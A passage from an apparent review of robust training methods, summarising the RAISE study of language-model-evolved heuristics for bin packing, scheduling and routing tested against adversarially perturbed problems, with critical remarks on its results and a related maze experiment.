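### Evolving heuristics against perturbed problems

The same idea works when the candidates are programs. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time. They started with only 5 training problems, each a list of 5,000 items.

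An outer loop improves the heuristics, and an inner loop looks for problems on which they fail:

1. The language model writes new heuristics or modifies existing ones, and the program keeps the ten with the best scores on the current problems.
2. After every five generations, the inner loop creates eight perturbed problems by changing the mix of item sizes, for example towards large items or towards a mixture of small and large.
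3. If a perturbed problem differs too much from the nearest original problem, the program scales the change down to the permitted size.
4. The inner loop evolves the perturbations for four generations, keeping those on which the current best heuristic does worst.
5. The program adds the worst problem found to the training problems and scores all ten heuristics again.

The inner loop makes no calls to the language model, so it adds only ordinary computing time. A changed problem may differ from the original by at most ε, measured as the mean absolute difference between the numbers that describe the two problems. Liu and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.010.

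In theory, each heuristic's score should be its worst result on any permitted problem. In practice, RAISE uses the mean over the problems collected so far, and the search keeps adding hard problems to that set. Liu and colleagues explain that if the score were the minimum, single outliers could dominate selection and make it unstable. One newly added problem could then reverse the ranking of all ten heuristics.

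They tested the heuristics on 60 bin-packing datasets with five other distributions of item sizes. The table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than the theoretical minimum, averaged over all 60.

| Heuristic | Excess bins |
|---|---|
| EoH, an earlier search with a language model on the 5 original problems | 5.5% |
| Best single heuristic from EoH-S, trained on 128 varied problems | 2.1% |
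| Best fit, a classical rule that uses the fullest bin with enough room | 2.1% |
| RAISE with ε = 0.002 | 1.95% |

RAISE did much better than EoH but only slightly better than best fit, which needs no training. For 1,000 items, best fit was slightly better than RAISE on average.

The excess depended on the choice of ε. With 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, it was 2.9% for ε = 0.001, 1.7% for 0.002, 2.0% for 0.005 and 1.9% for 0.010. The main results use 0.002, which was the best of the four on these test data, so they may be slightly too favourable.

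Without the inner loop, the average excess rose from 1.95% to 3.60%. Adding more problems would not have been enough to prevent this, since a version that added problems found by a cruder kind of perturbation had an excess of 3.98%. Two other versions are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe both, in similar words, as omitting the step that keeps perturbations within the permitted size, yet one had an excess of 2.01% and the other 5.96%. The tables give no standard errors, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between searches.

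RAISE's advantage was small on two other tasks, which covered 35 more datasets. In job scheduling with 20 machines, its schedules were 24% longer than a theoretical minimum, compared with 25% for the next best method. In vehicle routing, it was slightly ahead with 5 or 10 vehicles and slightly behind EoH with 15.

### Rare problems, small samples and set size

These experiments mostly test whether a policy can cope with rare or unfamiliar problems, and they provide much less evidence about overfitting to a small sample. In the maze experiments, a program kept generating new mazes, so there was no fixed sample to memorise. A search for hard problems would expose a policy that had memorised its sample, but a few new random problems would also expose it if a generator is available.

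RAISE comes closer to the small-sample case because it starts from five problems. Two of the 95 test datasets appear to match the training distribution, although the datasets are meant to represent shifted distributions. One is a scheduling dataset with 10 machines, 20 jobs and uniformly distributed processing times, the same description as the scheduling heuristics' training problems. On this dataset, RAISE's schedules were 23.8% longer than the theoretical minimum, compared with 24.6% for EoH. On the other, a vehicle-routing dataset, RAISE did about 0.5% worse than EoH. With only five problems in each dataset, these results do not show that adding hard problems reduced overfitting to the original sample.

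None of the experiments varies the size of the candidate set, so they don't test whether searching for hard problems becomes more or less useful as the set grows. The maze experiments compare training methods using networks of the same design, and every language-model search in the RAISE comparison had a budget of 1,000 programs.

The closest test was in Cheese on a Dish, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how many copies of the dish's position the network received as input, while giving it the cheese's position only once. With one copy, even random training was fairly robust. Extra copies made random training much more likely to produce a policy that went to the dish, but had little effect on regret-based training. The extra copies changed which policy training tended to find, but barely changed the number of policies available.
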